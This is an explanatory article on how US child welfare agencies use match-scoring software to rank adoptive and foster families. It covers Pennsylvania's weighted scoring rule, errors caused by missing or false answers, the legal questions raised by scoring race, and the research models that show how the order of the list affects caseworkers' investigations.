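# Software That Ranks Families for Children in Care: How Caseworkers Use the List and What Happens When It Is Wrong

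## How a child in care is matched with a family, and who decides

In foster care, a state takes custody of children who cannot safely live with their parents and houses them with relatives, with foster families or in group homes. The usual plan is for the child to go home. When that fails, a court can end the parents' rights, and the child welfare agency must then look for a permanent family, most often an adoptive one. Some agencies in the United States use software for part of this search. The software compares the agency's records on one child with its records on the approved families who might take that child (the candidate families) and ranks the families by a match score. A caseworker, the agency employee who acts for the child, then decides which families to contact and look into.

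According to *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the Administration for Children and Families' yearly federal count, 331,747 children were in US foster care on 30 September 2025. Adoption was the plan for 67,249 of them. A partly overlapping group of 46,308 were legally free, meaning a court had ended the rights of all their parents. Figures for the year before vary with the date and method of counting. *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (Dierks, Olberg and colleagues, 2021, since updated) gives 70,421 children waiting for adoption out of 328,947, while the newest dashboard gives 73,312 with an adoption plan out of 327,364. The Administration for Children and Families' *Data and Statistics* explains that "waiting to be adopted" was never an official category, and the federal tables now show adoption plans and court orders separately.

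Most children adopted from care do not need a search among strangers. Of the 43,380 children who left care for adoption in the 2025 fiscal year, foster parents adopted 42%, relatives 33%, other kin 10% and people recorded as non-relatives 6%. The remaining records are blank. Searches probably led to more than 6% of adoptions, because a family that takes in a child to adopt is legally a foster family until the court approves the adoption, and some agencies may record it as one. Still, ranked lists are relevant to only a minority of adoptions, and to children who are hard to place. Children aged 11 to 16 made up 32% of those legally free for adoption but only 17% of those adopted. Dierks and colleagues found that, among Florida children who needed a search, 16.1% had a final adoption within one year of the court order, 38.0% within two years and 49.0% within three.

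### From the court order to the adoption

The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange is a state service that recommends families to caseworkers across 67 counties. It served 1,853 children between 2005 and 2013. Their average age was 9.4 and 58% were boys, as Slaugh, Akan and colleagues report in *The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange Improves Its Matching Process*.

If the boy has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, a federal law, the Adoption and Safe Families Act, generally requires the state to petition a court to end his parents' rights and, at the same time, to start recruiting and approving an adoptive family. If the judge grants the petition, the parents lose the right to visit him, communicate with him or get information about him. The judge still keeps the case, and the Pennsylvania courts' guide *Termination of Parental Rights* describes hearings at least every six months until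 the child has a permanent placement.

His caseworker, who works for the county, looks first among relatives and families the local agency already knows. If nobody has filed a report of intent to adopt him, the caseworker has ninety days from the court order to register him with the exchange, under the rule in force in 2016. The exchange then sends the caseworker five to ten families to consider.

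Each of those families has already passed a home study, the written assessment that every state requires before an adoption. A caseworker visits the home, interviews the household, checks references and writes a report. Florida law requires at least an interview, checks of abuse and criminal records, a home inspection, an assessment of the family's finances, and evidence of training and counseling. Most agencies also describe daily routines, relationships, parenting experience and the family's reasons for adopting. The process takes three to six months, according to *Completing a home study*, a guide from AdoptUSKids, the national service that lists children in need of adoption. A private agency may charge $1,000 to $3,000, though families who adopt from foster care can often get this money back.

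The home study also helps social workers match families with children, which Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Adoption Home Study Process* lists as one of its three purposes. The study usually ends with the caseworker's recommendation about which children the family could best raise. The boy's caseworker therefore reads a description of the family that someone else wrote, perhaps in another county and some months ago. AdoptUSKids' *Being matched with a child* warns families that many matches are "paper matches", which workers make from the file without having met the child or the family.

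The next step, called the investigation, is to find out whether a particular family suits the child. (Here the word does not mean an inquiry into abuse.) The boy's caseworker usually starts with a short family profile and asks for the full home study if the profile looks promising. The caseworker then makes calls, often to the family's own caseworker before the family, and an interview follows. Meanwhile, the family learns more about the boy and can withdraw.

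The caseworker shares the decision with others. In Pennsylvania, a committee of social workers and other professionals advises on the choice. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C13.5 Matching an Adoptive Family with a Waiting Child* sets deadlines for the process in that state. When a family asks about a child on the state's adoption exchange, an exchange specialist must forward the family's home study to the child's workers within three working days. A review committee then has fifteen working days from receiving the study to write down its comments and select a family. A match also requires the family's worker and the child's worker to agree to go on. The family reads a summary of the child's history, with identifying details blacked out, and may refuse. If the parties cannot agree on what is best for the child, the agency withdraws the referral.

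The child and the family then begin visits. In Pennsylvania, the visits become longer and less closely supervised, and if they go well, the child moves in. According to AdoptUSKids' *Receiving an adoptive placement*, the number and location of visits depend on the child's age, the distance between the homes and everyone's schedules. After moving in, the child is still legally in foster care. A caseworker must see the child and the family at least once every 30 days and assess for the court whether they are ready.

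The court finalizes most adoptions between three and nine months after the child moves in, according to AdoptUSKids' *Finalizing an adoption*. Pennsylvania law sets six months and Florida at least three. In Arkansas, children aged 12 or older sign a consent and testify that they want the adoption, according to a flowchart of the court stage, the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *DCFS* (2020). AdoptUSKids reports that more than 98% of adoptions from foster care stay legally intact after finalization. That figure leaves out placements that fail earlier, during the visits or the months of supervision.

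### Two ways to search

At some point between registration and investigation, a family and a child have to come to each other's attention. Agencies arrange this in two ways, and how much work a ranked list can save depends on which one they use.

Family-driven search is the traditional method and still the more common one. When a child becomes free for adoption, the agency emails its approved families a short description of the child and invites them to express interest. The caseworker collects the replies, rules out obvious mismatches, such as a house that cannot accommodate a child's wheelchair, and reviews the rest, in most cases by reading the home study and holding follow-up interviews. In most places the caseworker must seriously consider every family that replies. A Florida rule requires the agency's team to rate each family on its ability to meet the child's needs and to document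 the scale it used. If the agency turns down an interested family because it prefers another, a five-person committee reviews the refusal.

The workload this creates varies greatly from child to child. An adoptions manager in Florida told Dierks and colleagues that the agency dreaded announcing a "cute" young child, who could draw dozens or even hundreds of replies. Each needed an individual answer, and a family that got none might complain to the governor's office or on social media. An older child with serious needs may attract almost no replies, and then the child stays in foster care and the agency advertises again later. Caseworkers have little spare time for this work. They often carry twice as many cases as they ideally should, according to Dierks and colleagues, though the study behind that ratio dates from 2009. The paper also cites research from 2023 as evidence that the problem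 has worsened since the pandemic.

The search is hard on families too. One adoptive father says that for more than two years he would fix his hopes on a single child's profile, wait 30 to 45 days, and learn that the agency had chosen someone else. He then joined a platform where caseworkers search for families, and he found his son within a couple of weeks. Adoption-Share, which runs a matching platform, posted the video of him telling this story, so it is a satisfied customer's account. Still, the wait and the repeated refusals are what one would expect when many families answer the same email and only one can succeed.

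In caseworker-driven search, the caseworker picks a family from the approved pool, tells them about the child and invites them to apply. The agency sends no general announcement. If the family is interested, the investigation runs as before. If they aren't interested or the investigation goes badly, the caseworker approaches another family. A caseworker who finds a family reasonable but not ideal may invite more families before deciding. When the pool runs out, the child waits in foster care and the search stops until enough new families have joined.

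This spares the caseworker from handling so many replies and spares most families repeated disappointment. It also gives the caseworker a great deal of discretion. Some caseworkers use scoring tools, while others start with families they know or rely on colleagues and rules of thumb. Dierks and colleagues, who also compare the two searches in a game-theoretic model, point out that caseworker-driven search can let one person's biases affect the choice of family, whereas an open announcement at least lets families put themselves forward. Slaugh and colleagues found some support for this concern in a 2011 survey of Pennsylvania caseworkers, in which 65% agreed that they knew of caseworkers whose personal preferences led them to view some families negatively. Family-driven search has a fairness problem too, because families with more time and better information are quicker to find and pursue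 a child.

Caseworker-driven search also needs a good database, because a caseworker who has to pick families out of a pool needs to know who is in it and what they can manage. A caseworker who waits for replies can work from an email list.

### Why temporary foster placement is different

Adoption searches take months or years, but a child removed from home in the afternoon may need a bed that night. The worker has hours, or at most a few days, to find one, which is too little time for scheduled committee meetings or a series of trial visits. In the 2025 fiscal year, 175,008 children entered care. At the start, 43% went to relatives or other kin, and 29% went to foster families they were not related to.

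Available foster homes are scarce. Nationwide there are 57 licensed homes for every 100 children in care, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *50 States Join A Home for Every Child* (2026). The ratio is a rough measure, because one home can take several children and many children live with relatives who aren't licensed. The shortage leaves some children sleeping in offices and hotels. In the summer of 2026, Wake County in North Carolina was housing as many as 20 to 25 teenagers at a time in a county office building, according to ABC11's *Wake County houses foster teens in office building* (2026). Philadelphia children have also slept at their agency's offices, according to CBS News' *Some foster kids in Philadelphia sleep at DHS office while awaiting placement*. In Texas, federal inspectors counted nearly 4,000 stays in unapproved places such as offices and hotels over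 18 months, according to radio station KURV's *Texas Foster Placement Shortage Leaves Kids In Limbo*. Texas says the number has since fallen sharply, though it now counts differently.

Software can rank open foster homes just as it ranks adoptive families. But when only one home has a free bed, ranking makes no difference, and a caseworker who disagrees with the suggestion may have no alternative. Ranking is most useful when there are many candidates and time to look into several of them, which is more often the case in adoption than in emergency care.

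### Where the list comes in

The ranked list comes after the home studies and before most of the investigation. Both family-driven and caseworker-driven searches can use one. Pennsylvania's exchange recommends families within a family-driven system. A Florida agency switched to caseworker-driven search in July 2018, using a platform that gave caseworkers a searchable, ranked database of registered families. The platform did not recruit families, manage cases or make matches automatically.

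Dierks and colleagues describe such tools as giving suggestions only. A committee of the caseworker, supervisors and other agency staff decides whom to investigate and whom to match. The reasons are partly legal, since the state has custody of the child, a court supervises the state, and rules like Florida's make a team of people responsible for assessing each family. The software also works from what is on file before anyone has made a call, and much of what settles a match comes out only in the interviews and visits. A family can still decline, even if it has a high score and the committee has voted for it.

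Under the formal rule, the list still has more influence than it might seem to, because a committee can consider only the families that reach it. In caseworker-driven search, those are mostly the families the caseworker chose to call. A caseworker with dozens of cases who starts at the top of the list may never get to the thirtieth family, and that family will not know it missed a possible match.

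The choice of family depends a good deal on how caseworkers treat the ranking. They can over-rely on the software by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by departing from it when it is right. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. A caseworker can make both errors in the same week, and to an observer either one looks like ordinary judgment.

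Researchers have paid far more attention to software that estimates the risk that a child will be abused or neglected than to software that matches children with families. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 papers and reports, of which 28 dealt with predicting that risk and two with matching children to foster parents. US federal policy nevertheless now promotes matching tools, under Executive Order 14359.

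## How software builds the ranked list and where errors enter

The software calculates a match score by comparing two forms line by line, one about the child and one about the family. The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange's tool is the best one to study because Slaugh and colleagues, who helped rebuild it, published the full scoring rule with an example. The method is common. The seven tools they compare it with, from other public and private agencies, also add up weighted answers, and some use as many as 277 attributes.

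### The Pennsylvania score

The child's form lists age, race, gender and special needs, such as a physical disability or a history of neglect. It also includes dozens of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child has asthma, tells lies, starts fights or has a parent with a criminal record. The family's form lists the ages the family would take, the races and gender it prefers, and the special needs for which it has approval. For each yes-or-no question on the child's form, the family answers "acceptable", "will consider" or "unacceptable". The software pairs every fact about the child with the family's corresponding preference. Slaugh and colleagues count 78 pairs in their text and 76 in their table.

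The exchange's managers gave each pair a weight of 100, 10 or 1, according to how important they thought it was. Age, gender and each of six racial and ethnic categories have a weight of 100, as do six special needs, including HIV and a history of sexual abuse, and five behaviors, including setting fires and abusing animals. Lying, stealing and fighting have a weight of 10. Questions about the child's past and family ties have a weight of 1.

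To score one family for one child, the software goes through the pairs in turn. If an attribute does not apply to the child, or nobody knows whether it applies, the pair drops out. If it does apply, its weight joins the points possible. The family then earns the whole weight for a compatible answer, half of it for "will consider", and nothing for any other answer. The match score is the points earned divided by the points possible:

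score = Σ(w × a) ÷ Σw

Here w is the weight of an attribute that the child has, and a is 1, ½ or 0 depending on the family's answer. The denominator depends only on the child, so it is the same for every family and affects how high the percentages are but not the order of the families.

The paper's example is a fictitious 13-year-old white girl and a family that would take a boy or girl between 10 and 14.

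| Part of the forms | Points possible | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | 100 |
| Race | 100 | 100 |
| Gender | 100 | 100 |
| Special needs | 60 | 40 |
| Health, schooling, behavior and history | 65 | 44 |
| Total | 425 | 384 |

The family scores 384 out of 425, or 90.35%, largely because it earns all 300 points for age, race and gender. On the 125 points that concern the girl's needs and history, it earns 84, or 67%. She has a history of abuse and a record of drug exposure as an infant, and the family loses 10 points for each because it is not approved for a child with either. She also lies, starts fights, destroys things and has serious behavior problems at school, and the family has said only that it "will consider" a child who does each of these.

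Giving age and gender so much weight makes sense, since a couple who want a toddler will probably not adopt a teenager. But once a list contains only families who pass on all three basics, those 300 points raise every score equally and no longer separate the families. A family that passed on the basics and gave the wrong answer to everything else about this girl would still get 71%, while a family that was ready for all her difficulties but had asked for a boy would get 76%. No single answer can take a family off the list, because the software gives "Unacceptable" zero points and still adds up the rest.

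### Scores that measure something else

The Pennsylvania score measures how well two forms agree. Other tools try to predict how a placement will turn out.

The best-known tool is Family-Match, which the nonprofit Adoption-Share runs. Ho and Burke (2023), in *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?*, trace it to online dating and report that Adoption-Share's founder, the former social worker Thea Ramirez, recruited a researcher who had managed algorithms at eharmony. The Associated Press's longer story, which FBC News ran as *Inspired by online dating, AI tool for adoption matchmaking* (2023), quotes a video in which Ramirez promised "a score capable of predicting long-term success".

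In Family-Match, families and caseworkers each fill in questionnaires, and the software computes what Adoption-Share calls a relational fit score for every possible pair of child and family. The caseworker then sees families with a high fit whose stated preferences the child meets, according to the organization's slides in the National Governors Association's *Leveraging Innovative Technologies in Human Services*. Unlike in Pennsylvania's approach, a family's preferences work as a filter and cannot make up for poor answers elsewhere. The slides also describe a second version, due in the fall of 2022, that would add parenting experience and expectations because Adoption-Share had found that both contributed to placements breaking down. The formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot calculate the scores themselves, as they can with Pennsylvania's rule.

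TFI Family Services, a child welfare agency in Kansas, developed ECAP (Every Child a Priority), which helps workers compare a child's needs with the qualities and preferences of foster homes. Part of ECAP is an assessment that determines what level of care the child needs. In *Assessing Risk of Placement Instability to Aid Foster Care Placement Decision*, Moore, McDonald and Cronbaugh-Auld (2016) tested how the parts of that assessment related to placement stability, or whether the child stays in a home or has to move again. They also examined how stable placements were inside and outside the recommended level of care.

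Stability is a sensible goal for foster care, where a child can lose a school, a doctor and friends with each move. It is less obviously the right goal for adoption, because a foster home can be stable for two years without the foster parents wanting to become the child's legal parents. ECAP's makers nevertheless adapted it for Maine's statewide adoption program in 2019, on the grounds that foster and adoptive placements have largely overlapping needs, according to the University of Kansas' *KU-backed software expanding to match children, adoptive families*.

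Some systems use simpler methods. *Search for adoptive families*, from the Tennessee Department of Children's Services, describes a state system that finds families who meet the criteria a worker enters for one child. The worker can check afterwards which criteria selected each family, which makes the result easy to understand. But a family just outside the criteria may never appear in the results, whereas under Pennsylvania's rule it would only lose points.

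None of these tools directly estimates whether a particular family will say yes to a particular child. Family-Match probably comes closest, because it filters on preferences and, according to its own website, its questionnaires cover willingness as well as readiness and aptitude. But a family willing to adopt a teenager in general may not be willing to adopt a particular one, and social workers in three states told the Associated Press that the tool often led them to unwilling families. Records of past placements are little help because they cover only families who took a child, so a model trained on them alone has no information about those who refused.

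For example, suppose one family has a 90% chance of making a placement last but only a 10% chance of agreeing to it, while another has a 70% chance of making it last and a 60% chance of agreeing. Approaching the first family would lead to a lasting placement 9% of the time, compared with 42% for the second. A list ranked by predicted stability would still put the first family on top.

Even a good estimate of acceptance would not settle whether a pair will pass the investigation. Dierks and colleagues give every pair in their model the same chance of passing, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In reality, some pairs must be much more likely to pass than others, and ideally a good match score could identify them.

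The tools also tend to use more information about children than about the adults who might raise them. Of the 50 papers and reports that Saxena and colleagues reviewed, 30 used a child's traumatic experiences as an input. Two used foster parents' preferences, one used their training, and one used their past performance. The child's own wishes can matter too. *The U.S. Foster Care System*, an overview from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gives the example of a child who wants both a mother and a father, or no siblings. The Pennsylvania rule had no item for the child's wishes, though the exchange later added questions about pets and about other children in the home.

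### Missing, mistaken and outdated answers

Unknown answers can raise a family's score. If the 13-year-old's caseworker did not know about her abuse history or her exposure to drugs, those 20 points would drop out of the total, and the same family would score 384 out of 405, or 95%. If the file held only her age, race and gender, the family would score 100%, and so would every other family that fitted on those three. A row of very high scores may therefore mean that the child is easy to place or that the file is nearly empty.

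A gap on the family's form has the opposite effect. Under the rule as printed, only a positive answer earns points, so a family that skips a question gets the same score on it as one that answers "unacceptable".

A mistaken entry can do more damage than a missing one. The exchange's staff told Slaugh and colleagues that some children carried labels such as "fire starter" or "animal abuser" for behavior the staff considered innocuous. Each of those labels has a weight of 100. If the girl in the example had once played with matches and somebody had ticked the fire-setting box, the family's score would drop from 90% to 73%, because the family had marked fire-setting "unacceptable". It could easily rank below families less prepared for the problems she really has.

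Families also have a reason to overstate what they would accept. In Pennsylvania, a family could call a telephone hotline, hear about a child and decline with almost no effort, so a family that answered "acceptable" to everything would hear about more children and could decide later. Families may also answer differently because they differ in how strictly they distinguish "acceptable" from "will consider". In either case, answering "acceptable" raises a family's score. The example family's score would have risen from 90% to 95% if it had changed its six relevant answers from "will consider" to "acceptable". The rule therefore penalizes careful families, and a caseworker may be right to prefer a family that answered cautiously and scored 90% over one that answered more confidently and scored 95%.

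The exchange could not tell how much families overstated on the form, because it had no data linking their answers to what they did when a child came along. Slaugh and colleagues persuaded it to start recording the result of each recommendation.

Information about availability also goes out of date. The exchange did not track how long families stayed in its pool, so the researchers inferred it. Managers thought that about 1,000 families were available at any time, and an average of 282 new ones registered each year. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average stay of 3.55 years. In that time a family can have a baby, move, adopt through another agency or lose interest, and the scoring rule does not adjust for the age of a form. No one knows how many of the listed families were no longer available, but with stays that long I would be surprised if the number were small.

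In foster care the same problem arises from day to day, because a bed that is free in the morning may be taken by evening. Kansas tried to solve this by ordering a real-time database of every licensed foster home and residential bed in the state, according to Open Minds' *Kansas DCF Awards Foster Care Placement Matching System Contract To Five Points* (2018). Such a database can show that a bed is free, but the worker still has to ask whether the foster parents will take a particular child.

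### Weights that missed what mattered, and code that failed

Pennsylvania's weights came from the managers' judgment. Slaugh and colleagues checked them against the records of 1,514 children with known outcomes. The managers had scored each outcome from 0, for a young person who left care without a family, to 1, for a completed adoption. A regression then estimated how much each fact about a child raised or lowered that score.

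Ten facts had the largest significant negative effects. The managers had rated three of them as highly important, two as of medium importance and five as of low importance. The five low-rated facts were wanting contact with siblings, being in contact with a former foster family, being in contact with birth parents, rejecting father figures, and having trouble accepting rules. Each was given one hundredth the weight of gender, which had no significant effect. The managers were most surprised by foul language, which they had rated as of medium importance. It was associated with an outcome 0.118 lower on the scale, a slightly larger drop than for an intellectual disability.

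The managers then moved almost every significant negative factor into the top group. In the example, the girl's trouble with rules and her contact with her birth parents would each go from 1 point to 100. The family had marked both as acceptable, so its score would rise to 93%. More importantly, age, race and gender would fall from 71% of the possible points to 48%.

This is probably an improvement, but a ranked list is meant to show which families suit a child, and the regression only shows which children are hard to place. It does not show, for example, that a child who swears does better with a family that has ticked "acceptable" next to swearing. To learn that, an agency needs records of which pairs it tried and what happened, and Pennsylvania was only beginning to collect them. The regression may also understate the effect of some factors. Four severe behaviors, such as abusing animals,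 had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that this was because managers already worked harder to find families for those children, and they left the weights for those behaviors unchanged.

A good rule can also be programmed incorrectly. The exchange struggled to coordinate the design with an outside IT contractor and to manage data from across the state. The contractor's version of the rule contained errors, and caseworkers received recommendations that were unhelpful or made no sense. The exchange eventually stopped using automated recommendations for more than two years, and its coordinators read through the forms by hand instead. Unsurprisingly, few caseworkers in the 2011 survey thought highly of the electronic matches.

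A caseworker cannot easily tell a programming error from a bad weight or a false answer on a form, because all three put an unexpected family near the top of the list. The rebuilt tool, a spreadsheet, made it easier to find the cause. Coordinators could change the weights for a particular child, for instance when they knew that the "fire starter" had only played with matches. They could also specify which counties a family should live in, which matters for a child who needs to stay near relatives. The spreadsheet showed a subtotal for each category and produced a report for the matching committee that compared the child and the family on every attribute. From the report, the committee would see that the family in the example had lost points for abuse history and could ask why.

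### The same few families on every list

Errors in individual scores add up to a problem for the whole pool of families. To measure it, Slaugh and colleagues listed the five highest-scoring families, plus any ties, for every active child in Pennsylvania. Only 7.7% of approved families appeared on at least one list.

They point out that the share would be higher in practice, because coordinators also consider where families live. Still, a shortage of places on the lists can't be the explanation. The exchange had 283 open cases in May 2013. If the test used a similar number, five places per child would give over 1,400 places, enough to list each of about 1,000 families once.

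The scoring rule is the more likely cause. A family that accepts any age, either gender, every race and every special need will score 100% for every child. Some of these families may be the most capable in the state, and a caseworker would want to hear about them. But they can't adopt every child, so most of their appearances on the list don't lead to an adoption, and families who have overstated what they can manage appear just as often. Something similar may have happened with Family-Match. The website Frederick Lantern, retelling the Associated Press investigation, reports that Virginia social workers complained of seeing the same group of parents for all the children.

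One of the two remedies the researchers suggested was to adjust the score so that it rewards narrow preferences. With this change, a family that asks for a girl scores higher for a girl than a family that would take either, and the same applies to age and race. In the test, the adjustment put 41% more families on at least one list, which only raised the share from 7.7% to about 11%.

The paper also proposes rewarding families who accept fewer special needs. I think this would be riskier. It would discourage overstatement but give families a reason to hide that they could handle some needs, a danger the paper mentions elsewhere. For a child with serious disabilities, it is worse when a family understates its abilities than when it exaggerates them.

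The other remedy was to make recommendations in small batches, so that coordinators could notice when a family came up too often and check whether it was suitable. The managers settled on monthly meetings. They also added their own rule that a coordinator must wait 30 days before recommending the same family again.

The waiting rule spreads attention among families and protects them from getting too many calls. But if the best family for a boy was suggested to another child's caseworker last week, it will be missing from his list, and his caseworker may not know it exists. Marking such families as temporarily withheld would let a caseworker with a strong reason ask for an exception.

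### Race as a scoring item

In the example, race is worth 100 points, more than all the girl's special needs combined. If the family had marked white children as "not preferred", its score would have fallen from 90% to 67%. The rule compares the child's race with the races the family says it prefers, and does not use the family's own race.

The federal Multiethnic Placement Act of 1994, as amended in 1996, prohibits states from discriminating by race, color or national origin in foster care and adoption placements, according to the South Carolina Department of Social Services' *SCDSS Corrective Action and Resolution Plan*. Congress was worried about delay, and *MEPA/IEAP, Guidance for Compliance*, from the federal Administration for Children and Families, explains that policies of matching children with families of the same race could postpone or prevent adoptions by qualified families.

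Federal guidance on GovInfo does allow an agency to consider race after a "narrowly tailored, individualized determination" that the facts of a particular case require it in the child's best interests. A standing item worth 100 points does not meet that description, because the software applies it to every child automatically, before anyone has looked at the case.

An agency might reply that the points reflect the family's wishes, not the agency's, and that nobody should place a child with parents who do not want a child of her race. That argument is strong for the final placement but weaker for the ranking, because a family can decline when the caseworker calls but may never get a call if the software has moved it down the list. An agency should ask a lawyer whether the Act forbids this use of family preferences before it turns such an item on.

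The federal government has enforced the Act against South Carolina. The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued findings against the state in October 2005, and the state later signed a compliance agreement, according to the office's *Protection from Racial Discrimination in Adoption and Foster Care*. ACF's penalty letter listed practices such as considering race in placement decisions, "color matching", applying extra scrutiny to parents who wanted to adopt a child of another race, and considering the racial preferences of children too young to consent to adoption. These were the state's own policies and practices, so the case does not directly settle how software may use a family's preferences in a score.

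Rewarding narrow preferences makes the problem worse, because a family that would welcome a child of any race scores lower than one that wants only children of the same race as the child being matched. An agency could reward narrow preferences on age and gender alone, but the test combined those with race, so nobody knows how much of the 41% gain would remain.

Basing the weights on past outcomes would not solve the problem either. In Pennsylvania's records, outcomes were 0.051 lower for Hispanic children and 0.034 lower for Black children than for other children with similar characteristics, though the difference for Black children was significant in only one of the two regression models. If families or caseworkers had passed over these children because of their race, weights based on those outcomes would keep sorting children by race.

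A better option would be to use the rebuilt spreadsheet's adjustable weights to set the weight for race to zero by default. A coordinator could restore it for one child after writing down why that child's case requires it. With the weight for race at zero, the family in the example scores 284 out of 325, or 87%.

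## How a wrong order affects the investigations that follow

A false label, a bad weight or a blank answer does harm by moving families up or down the list. How much harm depends on how the caseworker works through the list. In caseworker-driven search, she usually investigates families one at a time, in list order, and stops when she finds one that suits the child. Each investigation takes time. If she instead interviewed every family before choosing, the order would hardly matter.

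Suppose four families are available for a boy, and investigations would find them suitable with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A caseworker who starts with the family most likely to be suitable always does one investigation. She needs a second with probability 0.5, a third with probability 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) and a fourth with probability 0.24, which makes 2.04 investigations on average. If the list has the families in reverse order, the average is 3.05. Her probability of finding a family is 0.784 in either order, because she fails only if all four are unsuitable.

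With enough time, then, even the worst possible order costs her about one extra investigation. With less time it can also cost the boy a family:

| Investigations she has time for | Chance of success, best order | Chance of success, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 28% |
| 3 | 76% | 57% |
| 4 | 78% | 78% |

Time often runs short. The caseworker may have dozens of other cases, the boy may be close to 18, and home studies expire after one year, as Dierks and colleagues note.

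Small ranking errors matter much less than large ones. Swapping two adjacent families increases the expected number of investigations by the difference between their chances of success, multiplied by the probability that the search reaches that pair. In this example, swapping the first two families adds 0.10 investigations and swapping the last two adds 0.03. Moving the best family to the bottom adds 0.47 and cuts the chance of success within two investigations from 70% to 52%. Caseworkers therefore have much more reason to care whether the best family is far down the list than whether the third and fourth families are in the right order.

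### Why searching one family at a time saves work

Dierks and colleagues compare the two kinds of search in a game-theoretic model that treats the caseworker and the child as one party. Each child puts a value on each type of family, and each family puts a value on each type of child. Every pair has the same probability p of being suitable. An investigation reveals for certain whether a pair is suitable, but each one burdens both sides. A child or family that stays unmatched can wait for another chance, but values a later match less than an immediate one.

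In the model's family-driven search, the caseworker investigates every available family that is interested in the child and that she would consider for the child, and then picks the best of the suitable ones. In caseworker-driven search, she starts with the family she values most and stops at the first suitable one. If the same families take part, the child ends up with the same family under both methods. The difference is in the cost. When every family is available, the child's expected gain from one round of search is:

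family-driven: Σ (β × p × v − κ)

caseworker-driven: Σ β × (p × v − κ)

Here v is the value of a family, κ is the burden an investigation places on the child's side, and β is the probability that every family ahead of this one has proved unsuitable. The child's side bears κ for every family in the first formula, but only for the families the search reaches in the second.

If two families have values of 10 and 8, each has a 0.5 chance of being suitable, and each investigation costs 1, family-driven search is worth 5.0 to the child. Caseworker-driven search is worth 5.5, because half the time the caseworker doesn't have to investigate the second family. If the list reverses the two families and the caseworker trusts it, she does no more investigations than before, but when both families are suitable she stops at the one worth 8 and never investigates the one worth 10. Her search is then worth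 5.0, the same as family-driven search.

Caseworker-driven search also saves families effort, so they are willing to consider more children. In simulated markets with 50 types of child, the least patient families were interested in an average of 43.5 types under caseworker-driven search and 35.9 under family-driven search.

In their main theorem, Dierks and colleagues compare the two methods in equilibrium, where no child or family could do better by changing whom they are willing to consider. One outcome is a Pareto improvement over another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They prove that a family-driven equilibrium is never a Pareto improvement over a caseworker-driven one. They also give a case in which every caseworker-driven equilibrium is a Pareto improvement over every family-driven one.

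The first half of the proof mostly concerns pairs of a child and a family who would consider each other under family-driven search but not under caseworker-driven search. Considering each other takes at least as much effort under family-driven search, so at least one of them must have lowered its standards. In the model, a child or family does this only when it expects to do worse overall, so at least one of them is worse off under family-driven search.

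Despite the theorem, caseworker-driven search can be worse for some children. In one counterexample, two families prefer the same child, and both children slightly prefer the first family. Under family-driven search, the second family would have to put effort into an investigation whenever the popular child came up and would often lose to the first family, so it accepts the other child. Under caseworker-driven search, it puts in that effort only after the first family's match has failed. If it is patient enough, it waits for the popular child, and nobody takes the other one.

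How common such cases are depends on how much families agree about which children they want. Caseworker-driven search was a Pareto improvement over family-driven search in about 22% of 12,800 simulated markets, and the reverse was never true. More children did better under family-driven search only when families were very patient and had almost identical preferences. Dierks and colleagues consider this combination rare, partly because 1,364 Florida families gave varied answers about the children they would take. Their answers about age also varied but favored younger children. Three quarters would take a five-year-old, and the average upper limit was 10.5 years. So if patient families do pass over a child, as in the counterexample, that child is more likely to be a teenager.

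The theorem also assumes that the caseworker knows how good each family would be for the child before she contacts any of them, and that she contacts the best first. It therefore compares two ways of searching with a correct list, and does not show that caseworker-driven search is still better when the list is wrong. The example with two families suggests that its advantage can disappear in that case.

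### Why the most compatible family should not always come first

In the model, the best policy is to contact the most valued family first, because every pair has the same chance of proving suitable and every investigation costs the same. The proof uses Weitzman's solution to Pandora's problem, from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979).

Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she can keep only one prize. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. Her best policy is to open the boxes from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and to stop once she has found a prize larger than the reservation price of every box still closed.

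For a family that is either suitable or not, the reservation price is easy to work out. Suppose the caseworker already has an alternative worth z. Investigating the family costs c. With probability p she gains a match worth v, and otherwise she falls back on z. She is indifferent when

z = −c + p × v + (1 − p) × z

which simplifies to

z = v − c/p

The term c/p is the average cost of a success with families like this one. If one investigation in five succeeds, each success takes five investigations on average.

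If c is 1, a family worth 10 with a 0.2 chance of proving suitable has a reservation price of 10 − 1/0.2 = 5, and a family worth 8 with a 0.8 chance has a reservation price of 8 − 1/0.8 = 6.75. The caseworker should start with the family worth 8, though a list ranked by compatibility would put it second.

The compatibility order gives a slightly better match on average (7.12 against 6.80, counting a failed search as zero), but it takes 1.8 investigations instead of 1.2. After deducting one point per investigation, it scores 5.32 against 5.60. If the deduction were less than about 0.53 points, the compatibility order would be better. The right order depends on how much match quality an agency would give up to avoid another month of waiting, which no form or database can determine for it.

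Multiplying value by probability does not give the right order either. If the first family's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.4, its reservation price becomes 7.5 and it should now come first, even though its expected gain is only 3 and the other family's is 5.4. If the first family works out, the child gets the better match and the search ends, and if it doesn't, the other family is still available. Weitzman gives an example of two research projects in which the organization should first try the one that costs more, takes longer, is riskier and has the lower expected payoff.

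This argument for long shots depends on having time for a second attempt. A caseworker who can investigate only one of these two families should choose the one with the expected gain of 5.4. Weitzman warns that his rule can fail when Pandora can open only some of the boxes or faces a deadline. A caseworker may therefore need a different order for a boy who turns 18 in the spring than for a seven-year-old.

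When all suitable families would be equally good for the child, the rule reduces to ranking families by their chance of proving suitable per day of investigation. A family in a distant county with a 0.5 chance of proving suitable, whose investigation takes three days, should come after a local family with a 0.3 chance whose investigation takes one day. The best order in the four-family example depends on all four investigations taking the same amount of time.

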